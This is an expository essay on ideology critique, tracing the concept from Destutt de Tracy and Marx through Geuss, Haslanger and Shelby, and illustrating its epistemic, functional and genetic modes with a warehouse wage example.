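# Ideology critique and when the origin of a belief discredits it

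## What ideology critique is and the terms it uses

Ideology critique is a form of social criticism. Its practitioners argue that people should give up certain widely held beliefs and values because these are a kind of delusion and help keep unjust power in place. It grew out of Marxism in the 1920s. The Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, developed it into a general method, and later writers applied it to race, gender and sexuality as well as class.

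The theory behind ideology critique tries to explain why people submit to oppression. Wilhelm Reich, an Austrian psychoanalyst and Marxist, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Mass Psychology of Fascism*. He wrote that we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't strike, since it is easy to see why some do. The philosopher Michael Rosen quotes the passage in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* and accepts that the problem is real. Oppressive regimes typically serve very few people, so one would expect the majority to overthrow them easily, but very often it doesn't.

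The puzzle is much older than Marxism. The political theorist William Clare Roberts recounts in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* that Étienne de La Boétie wondered in the sixteenth century how whole nations could put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. La Boétie's answers were custom, trickery and the bribing of those who stand to gain. According to the theory of ideology, the ruled obey because they accept the rulers as legitimate, even though this goes against their interests. On Rosen's account of the theory, something in the structure of the society produces the acceptance that the society needs, rather than deliberate propaganda.

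Rosen rejects this answer, and the puzzle can be explained without it. Roberts points out that domination gives people good reasons to comply, because workers who fight for a different society risk their jobs and homes for something uncertain and far away. A worker who keeps working for that reason may understand her situation perfectly well. Reich's question therefore leaves open the possibility that workers are deluded, but it doesn't show that they are.

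### The history of the word

"Ideology" began as the name of a science. Roberts writes that the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word in 1796 for the study of how ideas arise. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, says it was coined in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror, which had ended two years before that date. Destutt thought that people who could trace their ideas and sentiments to their sources could tell the sound ones from those that rest on illusion, and that teachers could build a new education on the results. He wrote of illusions that form in us "a false and blind consciousness", which ideology was meant to cure.

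Napoleon made the word "ideology" an insult. Eagleton reports that he called Destutt and his circle "dreamers" and "windbags" and blamed them for his defeat in Russia. Roberts thinks the usual story, that Marx and Engels then took over Napoleon's sense of the word, is almost entirely fiction. Marx read Destutt in Paris in 1844 and copied out several pages of extracts. In *The German Ideology*, the manuscripts of 1845–46, he and Engels used the word much as Destutt had, for the project of freeing people from illusions by rational argument, which they thought ridiculous. If Roberts is right, this founding text of ideology critique attacks a project very like ideology critique. Its targets, the Young Hegelian philosophers, believed that false notions held the Germans in bondage. Marx and Engels replied that ideas have no such power apart from the material conditions and the class behind them.

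Marx left no single theory of ideology. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, finds three undeveloped accounts in his work. In the first, ideology is a superstructure of law, politics and forms of thought shaped by a society's economic relations. In the second, it consists of the ruling ideas, which are those of the ruling class because whoever controls material production also controls the production of thought. In the third, a class on its way to power has to present its own interest as everyone's, and tends to believe this itself. Baumann objects that Marx never explained how such beliefs arise, or how they stabilize a society against the interests of most of its members. Baumann leaves open whether the three accounts are compatible.

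Marx never called ideology "false consciousness", as McCarney (2005) insists in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, against many commentators. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx described the ideological forms as those "in which men become conscious of this conflict and fight it out", meaning the conflict between a society's productive forces and its economic relations. This sounds more like insight than delusion. McCarney concludes that Marx called beliefs ideological regardless of whether they were true. Christopher Pines, in a book also titled *Ideology and False Consciousness*, argues instead that Marx's concept does involve taking false things for true and is consistent with what Engels later wrote.

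In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a private letter written to the historian in July 1893, ten years after Marx's death, Engels describes ideology as a process that a thinker carries out consciously, but "with a false consciousness". The thinker does not know his real motives, so he imagines other ones, and he believes that his conclusions come from pure thought, his own or his predecessors'. Engels gives an example from economics. People saw Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who had favoured state control of trade, as the discovery of a truth that held always and everywhere, when it reflected a change in economic life. Engels joked that, on that view, Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

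The defect described in the letter is one person's ignorance of his own motives. McCarney notes that later writers nearly always meant an illusion that a whole group shares. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács did most to bring about this change, in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He wrote it without access to *The German Ideology*, which lay in an archive until it was published between 1926 and 1932. Lukács contrasted what workers actually think and want with the "class consciousness" that would be rational for people in their position. As Roberts reconstructs it, false consciousness is the gap between the two. A few years later, the sociologist Karl Mannheim extended the suspicion of ideology to every group's thinking, including that of Marxists, in *Ideology and Utopia*. This turned a method of criticism into something closer to a neutral sociology of knowledge.

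The Frankfurt School kept the criticism but dropped Lukács's restriction to a single class. According to Baumann, its members moved away from traditional Marxism as they watched fascism, Stalinism and American society's success in absorbing discontent. Theodor Adorno, one of the school's leading figures, gave its shortest definition of ideology, "necessary false consciousness".

### Descriptive and pejorative senses

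By the second half of the twentieth century, the word "ideology" had so many uses that people who disagreed about ideology were often talking about different things. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss sorted these uses by the question a theorist wants to answer. Eagleton's reader includes the chapter where Geuss does this.

An anthropologist describing a group may use "ideology" in Geuss's descriptive sense, to mean the part of its culture made up of beliefs, concepts, attitudes, values, rituals and works of art. Every group has an ideology in this sense, and saying so neither praises nor blames it. The group's members need not agree with one another. Geuss's example is baptism, which peasants in the Abruzzi in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950 both practised, almost certainly with very different beliefs and attitudes about it. Narrower descriptive uses pick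 out part of the whole, such as a group's world-view, which consists of the connected, widely shared beliefs about death, work and other central matters that its members will not easily give up.

The pejorative sense belongs to a different project, in which the theorist starts by observing that people are deluded about themselves, their position, their society or their interests, and wants to free them from the delusion. Explaining how they came to think as they do can help, since they may not believe they are deluded until somebody shows them this. Geuss adds that in most of the interesting cases the delusion is not supposed to be an empirical error, even a very sophisticated one. Only the pejorative sense makes ideology a ground for criticism, and "ideology" without a qualifier has that sense from here on.

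Geuss calls the object of criticism a "form of consciousness", meaning a particular constellation of beliefs, attitudes and dispositions. The term is neutral and covers both a medieval peasant's piety and a modern shareholder's trust in markets, whatever one thinks of either. The critic then asks which properties make a form of consciousness ideologically false, and Geuss considers three kinds of answer.

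- In the epistemic mode, the fault lies in the beliefs themselves, which may be false, lack support, or pass off one kind of claim (a value judgment, say) as another (a statement of fact).
- In the functional mode, the fault lies in what the form of consciousness does, above all in the institutions or relations of power that it supports.
- In the genetic mode, the fault lies in how the form of consciousness arose, or in the motives people have for holding it.

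False consciousness is a form of consciousness whose content, function or origin is defective in a way its holders do not see. Engels's letter, in which thinkers do not know their own motives, is closest to the genetic mode, where the defect is in the origin.

Rosen combines two of the answers that Geuss keeps apart. He defines ideology as false consciousness that plays a systematic part in sustaining a social order, and he reaches this definition by considering cases that a looser one would include. The belief that comets foretell misfortune had large political consequences, but that alone does not make it ideological. Political causes are not enough either. If scientists are mistaken about what causes BSE, the cattle disease, because a stingy government left them ignorant, their mistakes are not ideology. Rosen's definition fits the history of the concept better than a list of separate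 faults does, but it can obscure the need for separate evidence that a belief is false and that it serves power. A critic who has shown one may seem to have shown the other.

Whichever answer a critic gives, she claims to know better than other people what they ought to think. An old objection is that nobody is in a position to say so. Rosen grants that there is no such privileged position and no guarantee of being right. But people judge themselves in the same way whenever they decide that they were wrong to think or feel as they did. In his view, the critic has to justify the particular judgment she makes.

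### Truth, justification and defeaters

Whether a belief is true depends on how things are, while whether it is justified depends on the reasons or evidence of the person who holds it. A belief can therefore be justified but false, or true but unjustified. A traveller who consults the official timetable has a justified belief about her train even if a misprint makes that belief false. Rosen gives an example of a true but unjustified belief. A society without scientific astronomy might believe that the earth goes round the sun because its members identify the sun with their ruler and the earth with his subjects. Rosen still counts this belief as at least a candidate for ideology, which means that a critic can find fault with a belief without showing that it is false.

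In epistemology, a defeater is information that takes away a belief's justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence for the belief does not support it, though the belief may still be true. The American philosopher John Pollock illustrated the difference with objects on an assembly line. An inspector sees a box that looks red and concludes that it is red. The foreman would give her a rebutting defeater by telling her that the box is white, or an undercutting one by telling her that a red lamp is shining on the line.

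We can state the difference exactly using probabilities. Evidence E supports a claim P when E is more likely if P is true than if P is false (Pr(E | P) > Pr(E | not-P)). Under the red lamp, a white box looks just as red as a red box does, so the two probabilities are equal and the look of the box is no evidence about its colour. Suppose that one box in five on the line is red. Once the inspector knows about the lamp, she should give a red-looking box a one in five chance of being red, the same chance she would have given it without looking. She should now bet against red because most boxes on the line aren't red, not because of the lamp. If she has other evidence, such as a label on the box, learning about the lamp doesn't weaken it.

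### An example

The belief that market wages reward each worker's contribution has a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The descriptive part is that pay in a labour market follows what each worker adds to output. A woman who picks orders in a warehouse may believe, for instance, that the firm's finance director earns eight times her pay because he adds about eight times as much to what the firm produces. The evaluative part, implied by the word "reward", is that people therefore deserve what they are paid. One can accept either part without the other.

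A critic in the epistemic mode would examine whether pay does follow contribution, and whether the picker has mistaken a judgment about what people deserve for a fact about markets. A critic in the functional mode would examine what the belief sustains, such as her acceptance of the gap in pay. A critic in the genetic mode would examine how she came to hold it.

Both kinds of defeater apply here, as they do to the boxes. If payroll figures showed no relation between pay and output, she would have a reason to think the descriptive part false, at least for her firm. Suppose instead that she took the belief entirely from a company training film, and then learns that its makers would have told her the same thing whatever the figures showed. The film no longer gives her any reason to believe that wages follow contribution, and the question is as open as it was before she saw the film.

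## Criticizing beliefs for what they get wrong

A critic working in the epistemic mode has to show that people have made a mistake. In the chapter that Eagleton reprints, Geuss describes four mistakes that could make a form of consciousness ideological. People can make any of them even when they have most of their ordinary facts right.

### Values taken for facts

People can be wrong about what kind of belief they hold, and therefore about what would support it. Geuss gives the example of the early positivists, philosophers who thought that a statement has cognitive content only if some observation could verify it. On their view, no observation could verify a claim about gods, so theologians who claim knowledge of the gods misunderstand the status of their central beliefs. This criticism doesn't apply to religious people who claim no such knowledge.

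Few philosophers still accept the verification test, but the charge doesn't depend on it. A critic only has to hold that value judgments need a different kind of support than descriptions do. The philosopher Gustav Bergmann called a value judgment "ideological" when someone disguises it as a statement of fact or mistakes it for one. A manager who calls packing "unskilled work", for example, may think he is only reporting how long it takes to learn, when he is also judging what the work is worth.

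Geuss requires that the form of consciousness depend essentially on the mistake. If the manager could say openly that he values packing less, and go on thinking about pay as he did before, his outlook is not ideological in this sense. Exposing the mistake shows only that learning times alone can't establish his judgment, not that the judgment is wrong. The critic would also have to defend her distinction before she could use it, because some philosophers think that there are facts about what is good or just.

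### Social arrangements taken for natural ones

Geuss uses "objectification" for the false belief that a social phenomenon is a natural one. People take their own activity for a process outside their control. The classic case is commodity fetishism, which Marx described in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). In a market economy, people produce separately and deal with one another by exchanging what they have made. The terms on which they work for each other then appear to them as the values of things. A ton of iron and two ounces of gold seem equal in value, Marx wrote, just as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are equal in weight. Unlike weight, which is a property of the metal, value depends on how people organize their work. Marx compared this to religion, in which he thought people treat the products of their own minds as independent beings.

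A weaver who says that she can't change the price of linen is right, and she would be foolish to ignore it. But she makes this mistake if she thinks that prices are outside everyone's control, like the weather. Marx didn't expect a correct theory to change how the market looks to her. He remarked that the air stayed the same after chemists discovered which gases it contains.

To establish the charge, a critic has to show that the arrangement depends on what people do. She usually also wants to show that they could do something else, which takes a separate argument. People made markets, but it doesn't follow that a large society could manage without them. And people can sometimes change what is natural, as when they correct poor eyesight with glasses.

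### One group's interest taken for everyone's

The third mistake is to believe falsely that the particular interest of a subgroup is the general interest of the whole group. Marx thought that a rising class tends to make this mistake about its own interest, but the people who lose when that interest is served can make it too.

A case from the social theorist Jon Elster's chapter in Eagleton's reader shows why this kind of criticism depends on the belief being false. The economist Thomas Malthus believed that an economy cannot grow without unproductive consumption, or spending by people who produce nothing. Marx thought that Malthus wanted to justify the existence of the unproductive classes, to which he belonged. Keynes thought that Malthus had good economic reasons. Elster uses the case to ask what caused the belief, but a critic in the epistemic mode only needs to know whether Malthus was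 wrong. If landlords' spending did keep other people in work, their interest coincided with the general interest on this point, however convenient it was for them to think so. The critic would have to show that most people would have done better under some alternative, for instance if the rents had gone to labourers who would also have spent them. She therefore needs an account of what people's interests are and some knowledge of what would happen under arrangements that nobody has tried.

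### Beliefs that make themselves true

Some beliefs bring about the facts that support them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as an initially false view of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on the comet's orbit. Merton gave the example of an imaginary solvent bank that is rumoured to be insolvent in 1932. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. The failure does not prove that the depositors were right from the start, since the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

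Merton's real concern was racial prejudice. Many white trade unionists wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes and took jobs for less than the going wage. Merton grants that many Black workers had broken strikes. After the First World War, thousands of them were out of work, the unions excluded them, and many employers would hire them only during a strike. Merton argues that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. He gives no figures, and those industries may have differed from the others in other ways. But he makes the right comparison, because he looks at how the same group behaves when it is not excluded.

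Geuss's example has the same structure. If we think that the members of a group are lazy, unreliable and unintelligent, we may treat them in ways that make them so. He sees nothing wrong with holding a self-fulfilling belief as long as one knows that it is self-fulfilling. Depositors who trust a bank help to keep it solvent, and they can know this without harm. He objects when people use such a belief to justify what they do and the justification works only because they think the belief would be true whatever they did. He adds that most self-fulfilling beliefs also involve objectification. In his example, we mistake the results of our own conduct for the group's nature.

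A belief can be true and well supported and still fail to justify how a group is treated. Suppose a warehouse offers the members of one group only day-to-day work, and 60 out of 100 leave within a month. Out of 100 other workers, all on permanent contracts, 10 leave. The manager correctly believes, from his records, that workers from the group are six times as likely to leave, and he gives this as his reason for not offering them permanent contracts. But the decision depends on how many of them would leave if they had permanent contracts, and nobody from the group has ever had one. It might be 10 out of 100, as it is for everyone else. When he learns that day-to-day work makes people more likely to leave, he should keep his belief about how many leave, but he loses his reason for the policy. The discovery works like an undercutting defeater for the step from the belief to the treatment.

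Even then, the belief can give a person good reason to act if she cannot change the situation alone. Once the run on the bank has begun, a depositor who knows that a false rumour started it should still try to get her money out. The criticism applies more strongly to those who control the treatment, such as the manager or a union, or perhaps a company that designs AI systems around its belief about what the public wants.

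### The four charges against the wages belief

The order picker who believes that market wages reward contribution could be making any of these mistakes, and a critic would need different evidence for each. To show that she mistakes a value for a fact, the critic would have to find that she thinks she could prove from the payroll that "the finance director deserves eight times my pay". If she says that, in her view, people who contribute more ought to get more, she isn't making this mistake, and the critic will have to argue with her about justice.

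The charge of objectification applies only if the picker thinks the labour market fixes the eight-to-one ratio much as gravity fixes the speed of a fall. The critic could answer her by pointing to decisions people made, such as how the law treats unions and what the firm counts as output, and by showing that other decisions led to other ratios elsewhere. The charge does not apply to a picker who knows this and still thinks the ratio is fair.

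She might also believe that the pay scale benefits everyone at the firm. To refute this, the critic would have to compare the pickers' position with what it would be under a different scale. Showing that the director gains the most isn't enough, because the pickers may still be better off with the scale than without it if his salary brought in someone who kept the warehouse open.

Finally, suppose pay does follow output exactly, so the descriptive part of the belief is true. Pickers may add little now because the firm assumed years ago that they add little, and so spent nothing on training or equipment for them. To show this, the critic would need to know what pickers add in comparable warehouses that do train them. With that evidence, she could accept every payroll figure and still deny that the figures justify how the firm treats its pickers.

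### Ideological beliefs that are true

Self-fulfilling beliefs show that a critic may have to criticize a true belief. In Geuss's version, people are still wrong about what made the belief true. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, considers whether any mistake remains when they are not wrong about that either.

A girl of about twelve asks her parents for a crop-top to wear to school. She tells them everyone knows crop-tops are cute, and she doesn't want to be a dork. They reply that crop-tops are not cute and that she won't be a dork in her track suit. The daughter seems to know her school better than they do, since the pupils' reactions settle who counts as cute there. Yet Haslanger thinks the parents are right too, because the fashion sexualizes the girls who follow it and further marginalizes chubby girls. The puzzle is that the daughter should believe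 girls in crop-tops are cute if they are, but she also should not believe it, because the school's shared belief helps to make itself true and it would be better if it were not true.

Haslanger sees some truth in the reply that "should" has two meanings here, so that the evidence favours the belief while morality counts against it, but she thinks the reply is insufficient. People can't usually change their beliefs at will, and threatening to cut the daughter's allowance would not change her mind. The parents also seem to be accusing the daughter of getting something wrong. Haslanger contrasts "dork" with "member of the track team". Both terms refer to real groups in the school, but the parents have reason to reject the distinction between cute girls and dorks and no reason to reject the one between team members and everyone else.

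To explain how both sides can be right, Haslanger borrows a theory of truth from the philosopher John MacFarlane. In one example, Fred calls his oatmeal yummy and Ginger tells him he is wrong. If Fred meant only that it is yummy to him, she would not be contradicting him. MacFarlane holds that both are talking about the same proposition, but that its truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Haslanger replaces personal taste with the social milieu, meaning the shared habits of thought and the material things a person lives among. "Girls who wear crop-tops are cute" is then true when assessed from the daughter's milieu and false when assessed from her parents'. Her parents can disagree with her even though she has made no mistake about her school.

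Haslanger admits that this theory favours neither side, whereas a critic wants to say that one milieu is worse than another. She considers ranking milieus by how well people in them form their beliefs. But suppose the pupils' rule is to agree with a girl called Hannah about what is cute. Since their agreement makes things cute, the rule always leads them to the truth, so its flaw can't be unreliability. She also considers requiring the critic to argue from common ground with the people she criticizes. However, common ground favours neither party, and sometimes the parents are wrong, for instance if they object to their daughter taking a girl to the school dance. Haslanger suggests excluding common ground that people reached through coercion, but she leaves the full set of conditions open.

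Ten years later, Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, located the fault in the concepts and practices with which people form their beliefs. She was arguing against the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who defines ideology by widely held beliefs that misrepresent society and so help to sustain injustice. She points out that two people who disagree about whether a girl's behaviour is "slutty" may both be in the grip of an ideology, because both accept the concept. People also change their justifications for a practice while the practice goes on much as before. And if a whole society shares a mistaken belief, we need to explain why. Haslanger's explanation is that people grow up absorbing a language, a set of concepts and a habit of noticing some things and not others. She calls this public stock of meanings a "cultural technē". It is an ideology if it sustains injustice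 by guiding people into unjust practices.

People can form true beliefs with such concepts. Most of those who look after children, the disabled and the elderly are women, and an employer who believes this can confirm it by looking around him. He may then think it sensible to give work with tight deadlines to men. But if his belief is true and he has good evidence for it, a critic who calls it "ideology" no longer seems to be identifying an error, only objecting to the belief's results. Haslanger had conceded in the crop-top paper that it is unclear what is epistemically wrong with an accurate description of an ideological society.

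She has replied in two ways. In her 2011 paper, *Ideology, generics, and common ground*, she argues that an accurate statement can be systematically misleading. Someone who remarks that women do the caring may imply that caring is in women's nature, when the pattern actually depends on the social relations around them. One can deny the remark to block that implication. The error this reply identifies is a false belief of the kind Geuss calls objectification, so the reply doesn't cover an employer who knows why most carers are women.

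Her other reply also applies to him. In a summary of a talk for Occidental College, she describes ideology as a network of meanings that keeps people from properly appreciating what is valuable. The employer may have his facts right and still fail to see the value of care or the burden on those who provide it. This is also a kind of error, so "ideology" remains a pejorative term, but the critic can't demonstrate the error without defending a view about what is valuable. Part of the error also fits an account based on beliefs, since Shelby lists half-truths and the neglect of relevant facts among the faults of ideological thinking. Haslanger allows that a fuller statement of his view might escape her criticism.

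### What a critic needs in this mode

A critic needs a standard of correctness to call a belief wrong. Ordinary evidence is enough to test the claim that pay follows output. A standard for judging a society's concepts is harder to find, because the critic has usually learned those concepts herself. In *Ideology Critique from Hegel and Marx to Critical Theory*, Ng describes this difficulty as a choice between two unattractive positions. A critic who stands wholly inside her society may be unable to tell which parts of its thinking are ideological. If she claims to judge it from outside, others can object that her standard is arbitrary or paternalistic. Ng defends a tradition going back to Hegel, in which critics start from contradictions and failures within the society, such as its failure to live up to its own principles.

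Consistency may not be enough, though. Haslanger (2020) argues that ideology defeats the usual method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together. If the same concepts have shaped both, they may fit together well and still share the same fault. She thinks consulting a wider range of people isn't enough either if we take what they tell us at face value. She concludes that the critic needs a critical standpoint, and the critic would then have to give others a reason to trust it.

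Proving that a belief is mistaken doesn't explain why people go on holding it. Self-fulfilling beliefs are a partial exception, because treating people according to the belief keeps producing evidence for it. But Merton noticed that prejudice can persist without such evidence. Americans who admired Abraham Lincoln for working far into the night saw a "sweatshop mentality" in Jews who kept the same hours. Proof that Jews worked hard would not have changed their minds. Merton had little faith in educational campaigns against prejudice and looked for its roots in the structure of society.

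We can also prove that a belief is wrong without learning who benefits from the error. If the picker has misread the payroll, her employer may profit from the mistake and may even have encouraged it, or she may simply have skipped a line.

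## Criticizing beliefs for the power they support

An employer can profit from what his workers believe whether or not those beliefs are true. Critics in the functional mode ask what a form of consciousness does in a society, and they object to it for supporting something bad. A contributor to *Philosophy in the Contemporary World*, a series on the American Philosophical Association's blog, summarized the view in 2017 by saying that beliefs and practices are ideological if they have the function of promoting oppression.

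In *Knowledge and Ideology*, Morris describes this kind of critic as treating beliefs as things in the world, with causes, effects and a distribution across the population, and ignoring for the time being what the beliefs are about. The critic can therefore also study desires, ceremonies, forms of address and fashions, which spread through a population too and may also help to keep people in their place. Calling support for power a belief's "function" may mean only that the belief has this effect, and whether the belief exists because it supports power is a harder question.

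### Geuss's three versions

In the chapter that Eagleton reprints, Geuss distinguishes three versions of the charge that a form of consciousness is ideological because of its function. In the first, it is ideological because it supports, stabilizes or legitimizes unjust institutions or the domination of some people by others. Jürgen Habermas, the best-known member of the Frankfurt School's second generation, regularly uses "ideology" in this sense.

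Geuss warns that a belief can stabilize power without justifying it, though accepting a justification of a practice also tends to support the practice. Suppose most people in a country believe that the ruling class is strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile. They don't resist, so the rulers stay in power. But the rulers could hardly cite this belief to show that they have a right to rule. At most, Geuss notes, someone could use it to justify her own refusal to join an uprising that was bound to fail. So a critic who shows that a belief keeps an order in place has not yet shown that anyone thinks the order is just.

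"Stabilize" is ambiguous too. It may mean that a belief contributes to keeping the rulers in power, or that it succeeds in keeping them there. Even if it succeeds, other beliefs might have done just as well, and the rulers might survive without any of them. Adorno's phrase "necessary false consciousness" is therefore a much stronger claim, and a critic needs different evidence for it.

In the second version, a form of consciousness is an ideology if it obstructs the fullest development of the productive forces, such as a society's tools, skills and technical knowledge. Geuss links this version to a reading of Marx in which developing these forces is an inherent goal of human societies. The Frankfurt School recognized this strand in Marx and thought it was a mistake. The members of a village might believe that nobody should work on its ninety feast days a year. They produce less than they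 could, but they may prefer the feasts, and the belief may give nobody power over anyone else. Geuss suggests that to connect this version with domination, one would have to argue that people impose unnecessary hardship only when some group gains more from it than others do. The villagers seem to be a counterexample, if lower output counts as hardship.

The third version is that an ideology masks social contradictions. It can do this without containing any false beliefs, by diverting attention from them. For example, a town absorbed in its football team may overlook these contradictions while believing only true things about football. Geuss finds the notion of social contradiction too complex and obscure to treat adequately in passing. But if the main contradiction is that economic relations hold back the productive forces, as many Marxists think, this version leads easily to the second.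 The first version raises most of the difficulties and gets most of Geuss's attention.

### What is wrong with supporting power?

When we call something an ideology in the pejorative sense, we are saying that we should try to get rid of it. Geuss therefore looks for a kind of power that beliefs can be faulted for supporting. He analyses *Herrschaft* (German for "domination") by adding one condition at a time, and after each he asks whether we now have a reason to reject beliefs that support power of that kind.

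He begins with the power to prevent other people from getting what they want. The police have this power over drivers who would rather not stop at red lights, and the belief that drivers ought to stop supports it. No society can satisfy every preference or rely on people to settle all their conflicts peacefully. Some use of this power must therefore be legitimate, so a critic who shows only that a belief supports it has given no reason to abandon the belief.

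Geuss then adds that domination requires a claim to legitimacy. Invaders who ransack a country frustrate many preferences, but they don't exercise domination in his sense because they rely on force alone. Rulers exercise domination when they claim a right to frustrate people's preferences and the people accept the claim because of their own beliefs about what is right. Geuss, drawing on Habermas, calls this "normative repression". This requirement explains why domination needs beliefs, but the rulers' claim may be valid. If a court really has the right to enforce contracts, there is nothing wrong with a belief that upholds its authority.

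The next condition is inequality. Geuss thinks it would be odd to speak of domination in a strict religious community whose members all have the same power to correct one another, however repressive their life is. Adding inequality gives us the ordinary concept of domination, which covers the power of feudal lords over serfs. But unless unequal power is always illegitimate, a critic still can't reject a belief merely because it supports such power. Marxists in particular can't reject a belief on that ground, because they hold that at some levels of economic development a society could not maintain and reproduce itself without unequal power, and Geuss sees no point in questioning the legitimacy of what is necessary.

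This leads him to a last condition, that there is more domination than the society needs. He adapts it from the idea of "surplus repression", which Habermas and Herbert Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School, use differently. Geuss illustrates the difference with a poor society that depends on large irrigation works and has a ruling class of priests. Suppose we measure repression by compulsory labour, and each peasant owes 60 days a year, 40 for the canals and 20 for the temples and guards that keep the priests in power. For Marcuse, the 20 days are surplus because they serve only to maintain the priests' domination. For Habermas, they are not surplus if only the priests could keep the canals running. If an elected council could do it with 5 days of labour in place of the priests' 20, the society would need 45 days from each peasant, and the other 15 would be surplus in his sense.

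Surplus repression is a total for the whole society, regardless of who bears it. "Surplus domination" is more inequality of power than the society needs to maintain and reproduce itself. An ideology would then be a form of consciousness that supports or legitimizes surplus domination. Geuss again asks why we should reject such a form of consciousness, and whether surplus domination is always illegitimate and, if so, why.

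Domination beyond what a society needs does not always seem illegitimate. Suppose a country gives wardens the power to keep everyone else off a beach where rare birds nest. The wardens have power that the bathers lack, they claim a right to it, and most bathers accept the claim. The country would survive without the birds, so this is more domination than it needs, but few people would call the wardens' power illegitimate. Necessary power may not always be acceptable, either. A slave society can't continue as a slave society without slavery. If we ask what it needs to continue in that form, the slaveholders' power is not surplus, and a belief that supports slavery escapes criticism. If we ask only what its members need to live and raise children, we have to know which other societies they could have built instead.

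A critic in the functional mode needs a theory of which power is illegitimate before she starts. Lenin's *What Is to Be Done?*, which McCarney discusses in *The Real World of Ideology* (1980), shows how much this matters. Lenin used "ideology" for the ideas with which classes fight one another, and he spoke approvingly of socialist ideology. He counted trade unionism as bourgeois ideology, even though it arose among workers. McCarney explains that Lenin thought the workers' only interest was the early overthrow of the existing system. Someone who thought workers mainly needed higher wages could agree with Lenin about everything the unions did and still think they served the workers' interest.

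As a result, Haslanger says, a critic who relies on her own moral views is unlikely to convince people who don't share them, but if she relies on theirs, she is unlikely to arrive at the changes she wants. Some political theorists, who call themselves realists, have tried to develop a form of ideology critique that is not moralist. *Against Realist Ideology Critique* rejects this attempt. A critic could leave morality out and object only to errors in a belief, but she would then be working in the epistemic mode. If she objects to the power the belief supports, she has to say what is wrong with that power.

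### Why call a harmful belief a delusion?

Suppose the critic has a satisfactory theory of illegitimate power and can show that a form of consciousness supports such power. People then have a reason to give up that form of consciousness, but this doesn't show that it is a delusion, as ideology was supposed to be. Geuss points out that we can have many reasons to give up a belief besides its being false. For instance, it may be immoral or insensitive. A form of consciousness also includes rituals and attitudes, which don't seem to be things that can be false.

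Geuss answers that the delusion concerns what the form of consciousness does. If people would give it up once they knew its effects, they keep it only because they are ignorant or mistaken about those effects. Suppose a picker never asks her colleagues what they earn because asking is rude. The custom makes it easier for the firm to underpay some of them, perhaps including her. She is right that asking is rude, since everyone around her treats it that way. But if she would drop the custom on learning what it does, she is deluded by Geuss's test. If the finance director follows the same custom because he knows what it does, he is not deluded.

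Morris draws a similar line between ideology and other quiet forms of control. The authorities may lay out a prison or a factory so that large groups can't gather in it. The layout works just as well when the prisoners or workers understand its purpose, so he doesn't count it as ideological. An ideology works only as long as people don't see its connection with oppression.

Geuss's test suits customs and attitudes better than plain descriptions. A person can reasonably drop a custom because it does harm, but the harm a belief does is usually not evidence against it. Morris says that dubious social effects may lead us to reconsider our reasons for a belief, but don't automatically cancel those reasons. Suppose the picker believes that pay follows output, and learns that this belief weakens the union. The payroll figures are still as likely as before if the belief is true, and also if it is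 false, so she has acquired neither kind of defeater. If she gave up the belief to help the union, that would be wishful thinking.

A belief that affects the thing it is about is an exception. Resistance to a regime, for example, may be futile only because everyone thinks so and stays at home. People who learn this learn that their belief would be false if enough of them stopped acting on it together. Like the depositors in Merton's bank, each of them may still be right to fear acting alone.

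A more general test is whether people would keep a belief if they knew everything relevant, including its origin and its effects. Geuss's answer to the functional problem needs only the part about effects. His answer also makes the verdict depend on the person, because two people can hold the same belief with the same consequences when only one of them would give it up after learning about those consequences.

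### Shelby's combined definition

Tommie Shelby's account of ideology, set out in a 2003 article, requires a fault in the belief itself as well as a harmful function. Haslanger quotes his short definition from 2014, which says that an ideology consists of loosely connected beliefs and implicit judgments that many people share. These misrepresent important facts about society and create or sustain unjust social relations "through this distortion". The last phrase requires the misrepresentation to produce the bad effect, not merely accompany it.

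Shelby also distinguishes two defects that critics often conflate. As Morris reports, he calls an ideology an "illusion" when its content is cognitively defective, and he reserves "false consciousness" for a defect in how people hold it. Geuss's picker, who doesn't know what effects her custom has, suffers only from false consciousness. Someone who believes that members of one race are naturally lazy is under an illusion, whatever she knows about the belief's effects.

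Shelby draws on the American philosopher John Rawls for a theory of illegitimate power. Shelby asks whether a belief helps to sustain injustice in people's basic liberties, the allocation of vital resources, access to education and jobs, or the rule of law. This is an answer to Geuss's question about which power is wrong, but Haslanger worries that it only adds a third moral outlook to a dispute between two.

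In 2003 Shelby concluded from his account that if people came to recognize an ideology's cognitive failings, the domination it supports would become less stable, other things being equal. Those other things include economic conditions, control of the media and the strength of the opposing movement. With so many factors involved, the prediction is hard to refute for a whole society, but a critic might be able to test it in a single warehouse.

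Suppose that 60 of the 100 pickers believe that market wages reward contribution, and none of the 60 has signed a petition for higher pay. The union then shows them payroll figures proving that pay at the firm does not follow output. All 60 accept the proof, and 25 of them sign. The false belief was holding back at most those 25, and fewer if the union's visit alone persuaded some of them. The critic could find out how many by looking at a similar warehouse where the union campaigned without the figures. The other 35 held the same false belief, but something else, perhaps fear for their jobs, is enough to keep them from signing.

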